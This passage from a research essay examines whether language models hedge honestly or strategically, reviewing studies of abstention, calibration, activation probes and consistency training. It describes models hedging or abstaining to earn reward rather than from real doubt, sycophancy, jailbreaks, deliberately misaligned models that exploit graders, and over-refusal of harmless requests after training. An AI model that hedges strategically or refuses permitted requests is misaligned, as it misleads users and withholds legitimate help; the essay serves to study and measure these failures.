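| Qwen, former-state capitals it had known (four strict judges) | 90% | 100% |
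| Both models, all refused new questions (one strict judge) | 35% | 38% |
| Both models, all refused new questions (answer key) | 23% | 22% |

Almost all the capitals reappeared in the forced answers, and 89% of Llama's forced answers were the same as before training. Because "I don't know" earned half a point, answering had a higher expected score only when the chance of being right was above 50%, so refusing these questions lost points when scored against the true answers. The 35% in the third row doesn't show this loss because it averages the capitals with many questions that the model really couldn't answer, which makes the refusals look sensible overall.

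Chance is often the wrong baseline for judging a model's forced answers to questions it would otherwise decline, although it is the usual one. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) first required GPT-4o to choose among four answers to each of 1,000 questions, and it got 637 right. When allowed to abstain on a second run, it abstained on 566 and got 300 right. If those 300 were among the original 637, its forced answers to the questions it later declined were right about 60% of the time, far above the 25% expected from guessing.

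The abstentions could still be honest. The second prompt included the phrase "better to be safe than sorry" and a false warning that some questions might have no correct answer. Kumaran and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o became more likely to answer than abstain only when its confidence reached about 77%. An honest model following that prompt would also have declined questions on which it was 60% sure. The model's accuracy when forced to answer has to be compared with the accuracy that would have made answering worthwhile, which depends on how the grader scores abstentions.

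A forced answer also shows only that the model can still produce that answer. After training, Llama may give "Rome" as its best guess but have little confidence in it. Yue and Vance conclude that the judges changed whether the model answers but not what it knows. This is right if "knows" means "can retrieve", but they didn't report how confident the trained models were in the forced answers.

### Changing the payoff

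A more direct test of the second claim, about the reward, is to change how much hedging is rewarded while keeping the question and the evidence the same. An honest model should still state the same probabilities, but it should abstain more often when errors are penalized more heavily. So a probability that shifts from 0.5 to 0.8 when hedging is no longer rewarded points to strategic hedging, while an abstention that disappears may not.

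The easiest test states the payoff in the prompt. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points for models including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini. Stated confidence hardly changed, as expected of honest reporting. But the models still answered almost everything, when an honest model that took the penalty seriously would have abstained more. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 0.67, although a penalty of 10 makes answering worthwhile only above 0.91. Its decisions matched what its stated confidence implied only 26% of the time.

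The steady confidence therefore isn't evidence of honesty, because a model that ignores payoffs written in a prompt will pass this test no matter how much its training rewards hedging.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) shows that the test can also easily produce a false alarm. In the experiment, prompts told twelve versions of small open models to abstain if their chance of being right was below a stated threshold. Adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. A developer who compared two prompts that differed in both payoff and wording could easily mistake an effect of the wording for an effect of the payoff.

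Moon also used a check that needs no outcomes. A model that applies a consistent rule to fixed beliefs won't decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one. Without the extra line, the models made such reversals on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one made them on 40%. Random variation could cause some of the reversals, and Moon notes that stating a threshold might itself change what a model believes. Even when the prompt supplied the probability that the model's answer was right, the models barely applied the threshold, so much of their failure to respond to the threshold may come from being unable to use the number.

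Changing the reward during training has a much larger effect. Yue and Vance built a grader that rejected the same answers as a judge, then changed only its verdicts on the twelve capitals of former states that Llama answered correctly in training. Llama refused to answer 5% of the unseen questions about such capitals when the grader accepted all twelve answers, and 90% when it rejected all twelve. In both cases, the grader accepted about as many answers as the answer key did.

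The experiment shows that the reward caused the refusals, but the reward may have worked by lowering the model's confidence. Although the model received no new facts about the unseen capitals, each rejection gave it evidence that its answers were wrong, as well as taking away points. A student whose teacher marks twelve answers about former states wrong has an honest reason to doubt the thirteenth. A cleaner test of payoffs would change the reward for hedging without marking any right answer wrong.

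### Sampling the same question repeatedly

A model's stated doubt looks excessive if it gives the same answer in nearly every fresh session. When asked for the capital of the Roman Empire, Llama answered "Rome" in all 32 samples before training, but answered "I don't know" after training with the strict judge.

The samples have to come from a model that isn't allowed to hedge, or from a copy saved before the suspect training. Otherwise, a strategic hedger answers "I don't know" all 32 times, and the samples agree on a refusal. A forecaster that has learned to answer 0.5 will also do so in every session.

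Agreement among samples can also differ from the probability that the answer is right. A model forced to call a fair coin may say "heads" every time, although its honest forecast is 0.5. Yue and Vance found that when 20 to 25 of Qwen's 32 samples (63–78%) agreed on the answer to a trivia question, that answer was right only 47% of the time. If the model correctly stated a confidence of about 0.47 in these cases, the sampling test would wrongly flag it as hedging. The spread of samples also depends on the temperature setting, so a developer can make the same model look more or less sure.

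### Training hedges to match the samples

Some researchers use the same comparison as a training target. They call a hedge faithful if its strength matches how much the model's sampled answers disagree with one another.

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) drew ten answers to each training question and measured the confidence of each answer as the share of the others that didn't contradict it. They added a phrase to match each answer's confidence, such as "likely" for 55–70% and "certain" for above 90%, and trained the model on the results, without using the correct answers at any step.

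Their faithfulness score is 1 minus the gap between the confidence that the wording expresses and the confidence in the samples, averaged evenly over all levels of sampled confidence. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0.5 means that the wording is unrelated to the samples. Current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, according to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. Eikema and colleagues used training to raise the score of OLMo 2 13B from 0.52 to 0.78 on questions about little-known people and works. Asking the original model to express its uncertainty raised the score only to 0.58. The training lowered accuracy by at most 3.6 percentage points on any of three sets of questions.

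Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained models to attach a confidence score to each sentence. Training mainly rewarded scores that were close to the agreement among samples. Among answers whose scores matched this agreement well, it most strongly reinforced those where the model had correctly predicted how well they would match.

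These results weaken one innocent explanation for hedging, that models have no access to their own uncertainty. At least with training, models can describe the spread of answers they would give without first sampling those answers.

The spread of a model's sampled answers may not be the same as its belief. Eikema and colleagues define the belief as that spread, while Liu and colleagues describe the spread as an estimate. A model that has learned a common misconception repeats it in every sample, so confident wording counts as faithful even though the answer is false. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent this. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) instead use "faithfulness" to mean how little the truth would surprise a reader, so under their definition a confident falsehood is unfaithful however often the model repeats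 it.

The method can also misjudge vague answers. If a model's answers describe only what might happen, they never contradict each other, so the method assigns a sampled confidence of 100% and counts the model's honest doubt as unfaithful.

How well a method guards against strategic hedging depends largely on which model supplies the samples. Eikema and colleagues took them from the original model, so hedging couldn't change the target. Liu and colleagues took them from the model being trained, which could in principle match its stated confidence of 0.5 by making its answers less consistent instead of stating a higher confidence. Their separate rewards for accuracy and for confidence that matches accuracy should discourage this, but a developer who has no outcomes can't add those rewards.

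### Reading confidence from activations

A model's activations might show confidence that its answer doesn't express. A developer can record activations on questions where the model's confidence is known or estimated, find a pattern that separates high from low confidence, and then check which side of it the activations fall on when the model hedges. A model that hedges strategically would show the high-confidence pattern while giving a noncommittal answer.

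Kumaran and colleagues computed the average difference in Gemma 3 27B's activations between 25 questions it had answered with high confidence and 25 it had answered with low confidence, all correctly. They then added this difference to the activations, or subtracted it, while the model answered new questions. Abstention fell from 66.5% with the strongest push toward low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push toward high confidence. This suggests that the model's abstentions normally depend on something like confidence, not just on the topic or wording.

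They also tried to separate changes in confidence from changes in the rule that turns confidence into an answer, which is very close to the distinction between honest and strategic hedging. By their estimate, 67% of the effect came from confidence and 26% from the rule. This split is less informative than it looks because their measure of the change in confidence includes the probability the model gives to the "abstain" option. The model always picked its most probable option, so the measure partly contains the decision it is supposed to explain.

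The main danger with probing activations is finding the wrong pattern. Farquhar and colleagues showed that probes trained only for consistency and confidence sometimes detected an irrelevant word in the prompt. A probe trained on correct answers avoids that mistake, but it predicts whether the model will be right, perhaps from information the model may have no way of using. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiments, the model's stated confidence helped predict abstention even after controlling for its token probabilities, although it was worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Both measures seem to capture only part of the information in the activations, so a gap between a probe's estimate and the model's stated probability doesn't prove that the stated one is false.

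### Seeding questions with known answers

The developer can also mix in questions with known answers, preferably ones the model answered reliably before training. If the model hedges on questions it has been shown to answer correctly, that is evidence that the hedging is strategic.

Yue and Vance asked models for the capitals of about 270 former states and 65 present-day ones, and counted refusals only on capitals that the model had named correctly before training. After training with the four strict judges, the Llama models refused to name 89–98% of the former states' capitals and 1–6% of the present-day ones.

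Seeding can miss hedging if it covers the wrong categories. By those figures, a developer who had seeded only present-day countries would have found almost none. The overall totals wouldn't have revealed it either. On new questions generally, the models trained by strict judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 questions, while models trained with equally frequent random rejections refused 26.6. The judges had shifted refusals into certain categories without increasing the total. Yue and Vance noticed the problem with former states by looking through the judges' verdicts on the training answers, and they recommend counting rejections by type of question before training starts.

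For forecasts, the seeded questions have to be about past events, which a model may recognize and treat differently. Seeded questions also measure hedging only on what the model knows well, so they are little help in detecting hedging on a question where its honest belief is 0.65.

### An example with 200 questions

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 for each of 200 yes-or-no questions. The developer then asks the same questions but requires a yes or a no, and 150 of the answers are right.

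What the result shows depends first on how many of the 200 questions had "no" as the correct answer. If 150 did, a model that always says "no" would do equally well, and the result shows only that the model can guess the base rate. If exactly half did, guessing would get about 100 right, with a standard deviation of about 7, so the chance of getting 150 right is less than one in a billion. The model's accuracy on such questions is probably between 69% and 81%.

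This shows that the model, under the forced-choice prompt, had information that its answers of 0.5 left out. Giving each forced answer a probability of 0.75 would have lowered its Brier score from 0.25 to 0.1875. The model may have left out even more. If it knew 100 of the answers for certain and guessed the other 100, getting half of those right, it could have scored 0.125, and half of its 0.5 answers would have been honest.

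A model's answer to a forced choice doesn't establish that it believed anything other than 0.5 when it first gave that probability. The forced choice may have set off reasoning that the request for a probability did not. A person asked for the chance that 1,003 is prime might say "no idea, 50%", but if told to answer yes or no, might try a few divisors, find that 17 × 59 = 1,003, and answer no. Both answers would be honest, because the person's belief changed in between.

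The table lists this explanation with two other innocent ones and the strategic one. Each follow-up uses the same 200 questions.

| Why the model said 0.5 | Follow-up | Result if this is the reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The forced choice set off reasoning | Have it reason for the same length of time, then ask for a probability | The probabilities move away from 0.5, toward the right answers |
| It can produce right answers but can't tell that they are reliable | Offer it a choice between a bet on its own answer and a bet with a 60% chance of winning | It prefers the 60% bet |
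| It writes 0.5 out of habit | Put the same request to a copy trained without any reward for hedging | The copy also says 0.5 |
| Hedging earned it a better reward | Put the same request to the same copy | The copy gives more committed probabilities, with the same forced accuracy |

The last row is the table's strongest evidence of strategic hedging, but as with the capitals, the training reward may have lowered the model's confidence and not just its willingness to express it. The bet helps distinguish these possibilities. If the model stakes points on its own answers at 60% or better but still reports 0.5, its bets don't match its reported confidence, most likely because of the reward. If it turns down the bet, the reward may have lowered its actual confidence.

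## Whether consistency training makes language models less decisive

Consistency training rewards a model for giving matching or compatible answers across related inputs. Pres and colleagues warn that it may produce overly conservative models. But it could also make models more decisive, because a model rewarded for agreeing with other answers can earn that reward by settling on one definite answer and repeating it.

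Pres and colleagues illustrate their proposal with an example that shows both effects. One user asks a model to confirm that the flavor enhancer MSG is safe, and another asks it to confirm that MSG is harmful. An inconsistent model tells the first user that MSG is totally safe and the second that people shouldn't eat too much of it. A consistent model adds a caveat for the first user, saying that MSG is safe but that too much is still bad, and gives the second user a more definite answer, saying that research shows MSG is safe.

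### What decides the direction

Suppose a model is asked in many separate sessions what year a certain bridge opened. The table shows its answers and the average reward each earns under two rules. One rule gives a point for matching the most common answer, and the other gives a point for not contradicting the answer from another randomly chosen session.

| Answer | Share of sessions | Reward for matching the majority | Reward for not contradicting |
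| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "1932" | 50% | 1 | 0.70 |
| "1936" | 30% | 0 | 0.50 |
| "In the 1930s" | 20% | 0 | 1 |

Rewarding a match with the most common answer pushes the model toward "1932". If the reward is instead for avoiding contradiction, training favors "in the 1930s", which fits every other answer, but doesn't necessarily make the model give it every time. In the simplest picture of such training, each answer's share grows at a rate equal to its reward minus the average reward. "1936" disappears, and "1932" then no longer conflicts with any remaining answer. Training stops with half of the answers vague, up from a fifth.

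A developer can also train the model to copy its earlier answers. About 20% of the answers then stay vague, because the model learns to reproduce the same mixture of vague and definite ones.

The result also depends on whether the model can hedge. If it has to name a year, only "1932" and "1936" remain, and avoiding contradiction favors the more common of the two, as the majority rule does. The same applies to Internal Coherence Maximization, which allows only the labels "True" and "False".

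Pres and colleagues suggest rewarding specificity and penalizing the model for drifting too far from its original behavior. In the example, a bonus of 0.4 for naming a year would raise the score for "1932" to 1.10, above the 1.00 for "in the 1930s". It would also raise the score for "1936" to 0.90, although that answer is no better supported than before. A penalty for drift doesn't add an incentive to name a year, but it only slows the move toward vague answers.

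### Agreement among sampled answers

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, analyze the majority rule, under which the developer samples several answers to a question and gives a point to every copy of the most frequent one and nothing to the rest. They prove that training drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is right.

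For example, suppose a model gives a wrong answer 55% of the time and the right one 45% of the time. In a sample of nine, the wrong answer wins the vote about 62% of the time, so on balance training makes it more common. It then wins more often and becomes more common still.

The probability reaches 1 only if training doesn't penalize the model for moving away from the original model. The objective that Zhang and colleagues start from includes such a penalty, with weight λ. If the same answer always wins the vote, the best policy under that objective multiplies that answer's odds by e^(1/λ). With λ = 1, an answer that started at 55% ends at 77%. With λ = 0.1, it ends above 99.9%.

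The majority rule makes a model more decisive only if its most common answer is a decisive one. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model can earn the reward by answering "0" to every math problem. "I don't know" would work equally well if the developer counted it as an answer. On hard questions, it might be the most common answer even with a small share of the total, because wrong guesses tend to differ. If 15% of the answers are "I don't know" and no single guess exceeds 10%, training with the majority rule pushes the model to abstain every time. Abstaining may be the right policy on such a question, but the model would get the same reward for it if the 10% guess were correct.

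In practice, training with majority voting raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on a set of 500 competition math problems from 63.6% to 67.8%, about the same as training on the correct answers (67.4%). But Zhang and colleagues report that performance collapses as this training continues, which they attribute to the effect in their proof. They measured accuracy and the variety of the models' reasoning, not how often the models declined to answer. Since a nonanswer counts as wrong, the higher accuracy at least shows that abstention can't have become widespread.

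Zhang and colleagues instead propose rewarding solutions whose reasoning agrees with their own final answer. They sample several solutions to a problem and collect the final answers. After each step of a solution, they measure which of those answers the model is now most likely to give. A solution scores well if its steps point to its own answer from early on. On the exam benchmark MMLU, the steps of correct solutions pointed to their own answer 82% of the time, compared with 24% for incorrect solutions.

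Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 68.2% on the competition problems with this reward and a bonus for unlikely steps, which keeps the solutions varied. The reward is higher when the model settles on an answer early, but settling early on "this can't be determined" would score equally well.

### Agreement with the model's own judgment

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15 was true or false. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) measured this kind of inconsistency in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* by asking models to check their own answers. In the simplest version of the test, a model can be perfectly consistent by calling every answer correct.

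They closed this loophole by adding randomness. On some tasks, they randomly asked the model for either a right answer or a deliberately wrong one, and later had it judge which kind the answer was. On others, the model had to identify its own preferred answer from two options in random order. A model that always gives the same verdict now scores about 50%.

Asking for right and wrong answers at random also catches some evasive answers. If a model gives the same stock reply to requests for harmless and harmful responses, no one can tell from its later verdict which one the developer requested, so the model also scores about 50%. On a set of harmful questions, OpenAI's models always gave the same template reply, so Li and colleagues left those models' scores for that task out of the results.

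To improve consistency, they had Alpaca-30B, an open model, answer questions and judge its own answers. They kept only the pairs in which answer and judgment agreed, trained the model on those, and repeated the process. Average consistency across six tasks rose from 60% to 93% after two rounds. The starting figure is 65% if the original model reasons step by step on the two arithmetic tasks. Training on all the pairs, including inconsistent ones, resulted in 63% consistency.

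Li and colleagues did not report how often the model hedged, but they counted a trivia answer as right only if it exactly matched the reference, so a vague answer would have counted as wrong. Accuracy was 66.3% before training and 67.5% after three rounds. The model therefore could not have become much vaguer on questions it used to get right unless it also learned to answer others.

Consistency and accuracy diverged on one task, in which the model had to change a single number in an equation to reach a given total. The share of correct solutions rose from 44% to 63% in the first round, then fell to 48% by the third, while consistency kept rising, from 82% to 97%. This could happen without hedging, since wrong answers can also be consistent with each other.

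### Agreement with and without a misleading cue

Another kind of consistency training teaches a model to ignore parts of a prompt that shouldn't affect its answer. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied it to sycophancy and jailbreaks. Sycophancy is when a model adopts a user's mistaken opinion. Jailbreaks are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for example as role-play, so that the model complies.

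They used two methods. In bias-augmented consistency training, the model first answers a plain question, such as "What is 2 + 2?". The developer then adds a misleading cue, such as a remark that the user likes the answer 5, and trains the model to give its original answer anyway. Activation consistency training instead trains the model's internal activations on the prompt with the cue to match those on the plain prompt. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they trained separately for each problem.

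| Trained against | Measure | Before | Copying answers | Copying activations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | Avoids the wrong answer a user suggests | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
| Sycophancy | Exam accuracy with no suggestion | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with harmful requests (ClearHarm) | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Jailbreaks | Answers harmless requests (XSTest) | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |
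| Jailbreaks | Answers harmless requests (WildJailbreak) | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

The last two rows come closest to measuring abstention before and after consistency training. Both test sets contain harmless requests that look harmful. After learning to copy its own answers, the model refused about a quarter of these requests in WildJailbreak, compared with 2% before. That change is too large to be chance, even with only 105 prompts. The smaller drop in answered requests on XSTest, which had 86 prompts, is less certain.

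Every answer the model learned to copy in the jailbreak experiment was a refusal, because Irpan and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused when asked plainly but answered when disguised. The experiment therefore doesn't show that consistency training favors refusal in general. In the sycophancy experiment, where the model learned to copy its own answers to exam questions, accuracy on questions without a suggested answer fell by only about one point, and it rose slightly for the two largest open models they tested, Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 3 27B.

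Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests, with normal answers to copy, would prevent the unnecessary refusals. They note that they chose the training settings by a score that combined safety and helpfulness, and that some other settings reduced helpfulness less but also improved safety less.

Their sycophancy measure could miss hedging that occurs only when a user gives an opinion. It counts how often the model picks the wrong answer the user suggested, so a model that declined to answer in those cases would get a perfect score. Its exam accuracy wouldn't fall either, because the exam questions include no opinions. Training on copied answers gives the model no reason to hedge this way, but a different reward might.

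Vague answers could also go unnoticed in the jailbreak tests, which recorded only whether the model refused, not how good its answers were. Irpan and colleagues noticed that Gemini sometimes dodged a harmful request by staying in character and discussing the subject without giving the instructions. It did this more often after training on activations than after training on answers. Dodging is fine when the request is harmful, but the grader might count a similar response to a harmless request as an answer.

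A 2026 variant called rate matching lets the model word its answers freely. The developer samples many answers with and without the cue, and rewards the model for making one outcome, such as choosing the suggested answer, equally common in both cases. It was meant to avoid a side effect of copying, which taught models to stop mentioning the cue even when it still influenced them.

This freedom makes hedging possible again. Suppose a model chooses answer B in 20% of sessions without the cue and 50% with it. Any response other than B to the prompt with the cue narrows the gap, including "I can't say". Rate matching includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, which makes hedging less likely. The developer could also match the rate of abstention, so that the model couldn't close the gap by abstaining more often when the cue is present.

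### Seven methods on deliberately misaligned models

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) is the broadest test so far of how consistency training affects other behavior. Africa and Mani fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave in one of four ways, producing 108 misaligned models, and then applied seven consistency methods.

Two of the methods are those that Irpan and colleagues used. In the other five, the model produces its own training examples:

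- It chooses the answer it finds most probable out of three.
- It generates answers by three different sampling procedures, and a separate ranking model chooses one.
- It answers in three formats (plain, step by step and structured data), and the developer keeps the plain answer only if it agrees with at least one of the others.
- It writes a draft and then an improved version.
- It grades its own answer and learns to produce the grade along with it.

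The table shows how often training reduced the misbehavior across all methods, and the average change for the two methods that use misleading cues.

| Misbehavior | Runs in which it became less common | Average change, copying answers | Average change, copying activations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exploiting flaws in a test or grader | 63% | −48.5 points | −55.2 points |
| Broadly harmful behavior after narrow training | 72% | −17.5 | −17.2 |
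| Relying on an irrelevant feature of the text | 50% | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Africa and Mani found that sycophancy became worse under the same two methods that had reduced it for Irpan and colleagues. They explain that their models were already sycophantic, so the answers the models learned to copy were often sycophantic. By the same reasoning, a model that hedges on plain questions will probably learn from this kind of training to hedge on the others too.

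The experiment doesn't show whether the models became more or less decisive. Africa and Mani list four general benchmarks and a specific test for each kind of misbehavior, but no rate of hedging or abstention. The sycophantic models learned to confirm a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, which is a definite response, so the increase in sycophancy was not an increase in hedging. The improvements are harder to interpret. For example, some of the models had learned to give risky financial advice, and they would probably count as less harmful whether they switched to "it depends on your circumstances" or to clear, sensible advice.

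Some evidence suggests the models did not become more likely to refuse in general. Their average score on StrongREJECT, a test of how fully models comply with harmful requests, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, on a scale where 0 means no harmful help. The score rose in 489 of 494 runs.

Africa and Mani also prove a result that applies to hedging if one replaces "misaligned" with "hedged". A method that samples several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one makes hedging more common if hedged answers tend to score higher, and less common if they tend to score lower. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are hedged and the method keeps the best of three. If hedged answers always outscore the others, they make up 49% of the training examples. If they always score lower, they make up less than 1%. If the score is unrelated to hedging, they stay at 20%. Before training, a developer can score a few hundred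 answers to see whether the hedged ones score higher or lower than the rest.

Filtering by agreement across formats can have a similar effect. Suppose 20% of the answers are vague, and vague answers match the answer given in another format 95% of the time, but specific ones only 70%. After filtering, 25% of the remaining examples are vague. If the model learns to reproduce that mixture and the developer repeats the process with the same rates of agreement, the vague share reaches 38% after three rounds.

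For misbehavior, though, selection mattered less than this theory suggests. In most cases, higher-scoring and lower-scoring answers were about equally misaligned. Africa and Mani also ran a control in which the model trained on a single answer of its own to each question, with no selection. This reduced test exploitation by 7 points and left sycophancy about the same. Much of the effect of consistency training may therefore come simply from training a model on its own output, and the same could be true of any change in hedging.

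### An experiment that would measure hedging directly

The studies above measure refusals in one special case, and for the rest readers must infer hedging from accuracy. That inference is weak because the best evidence comes from exams, trivia and mathematics, where a hedge counts as a wrong answer or isn't allowed. The concern is that consistency training may make models hedge more in free-form answers to questions that nobody can grade. Two results from earlier sections make this plausible. Correcting a forecaster's negation errors by arbitrage made it less accurate and seemed to move its forecasts toward 0.5, and models trained to avoid factual errors became evasive.

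A direct experiment would begin with one model and several thousand pairs of related questions with known answers, which the developer doesn't use in training. The developer would train separate copies of the model on four rules: matching the majority, avoiding contradiction, copying earlier answers, and, as a control, training on a single unselected answer. The developer would try each rule with yes-or-no answers only, with "I don't know" as an extra option, and with free-form answers. Training each combination with and without a penalty for drifting from the original model would produce 24 versions.

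Before and after training, the developer would record four things on new questions:

- how often the model abstains
- how often its answer is compatible with both "yes" and "no"
- how far its probabilities are from the base rate, when asked for them
- how often it is right when forced to answer the questions on which it hedges

The forced answers, together with the follow-up tests in the previous section, would help show whether any new hedging was honest.

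About 700 questions per version would usually be enough to detect an increase in hedging from 10% to 15%. The training runs would probably cost more than the questions. Africa and Mani found that the variation between runs was often larger than the average effect, so each version would need several runs with different random seeds.

The bridge example suggests that hedging should increase most among models that are rewarded for avoiding contradiction, can answer freely and are not penalized for drift. It should change little among models that copy earlier answers. If hedging increased equally in the control, the cause would be training on the model's own output, not the reward for consistency.

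An easier first step would be to reuse existing experiments. Africa and Mani have published their code, so other researchers could recreate some of their models, ask each one the same questions before and after consistency training, and count the hedged answers.
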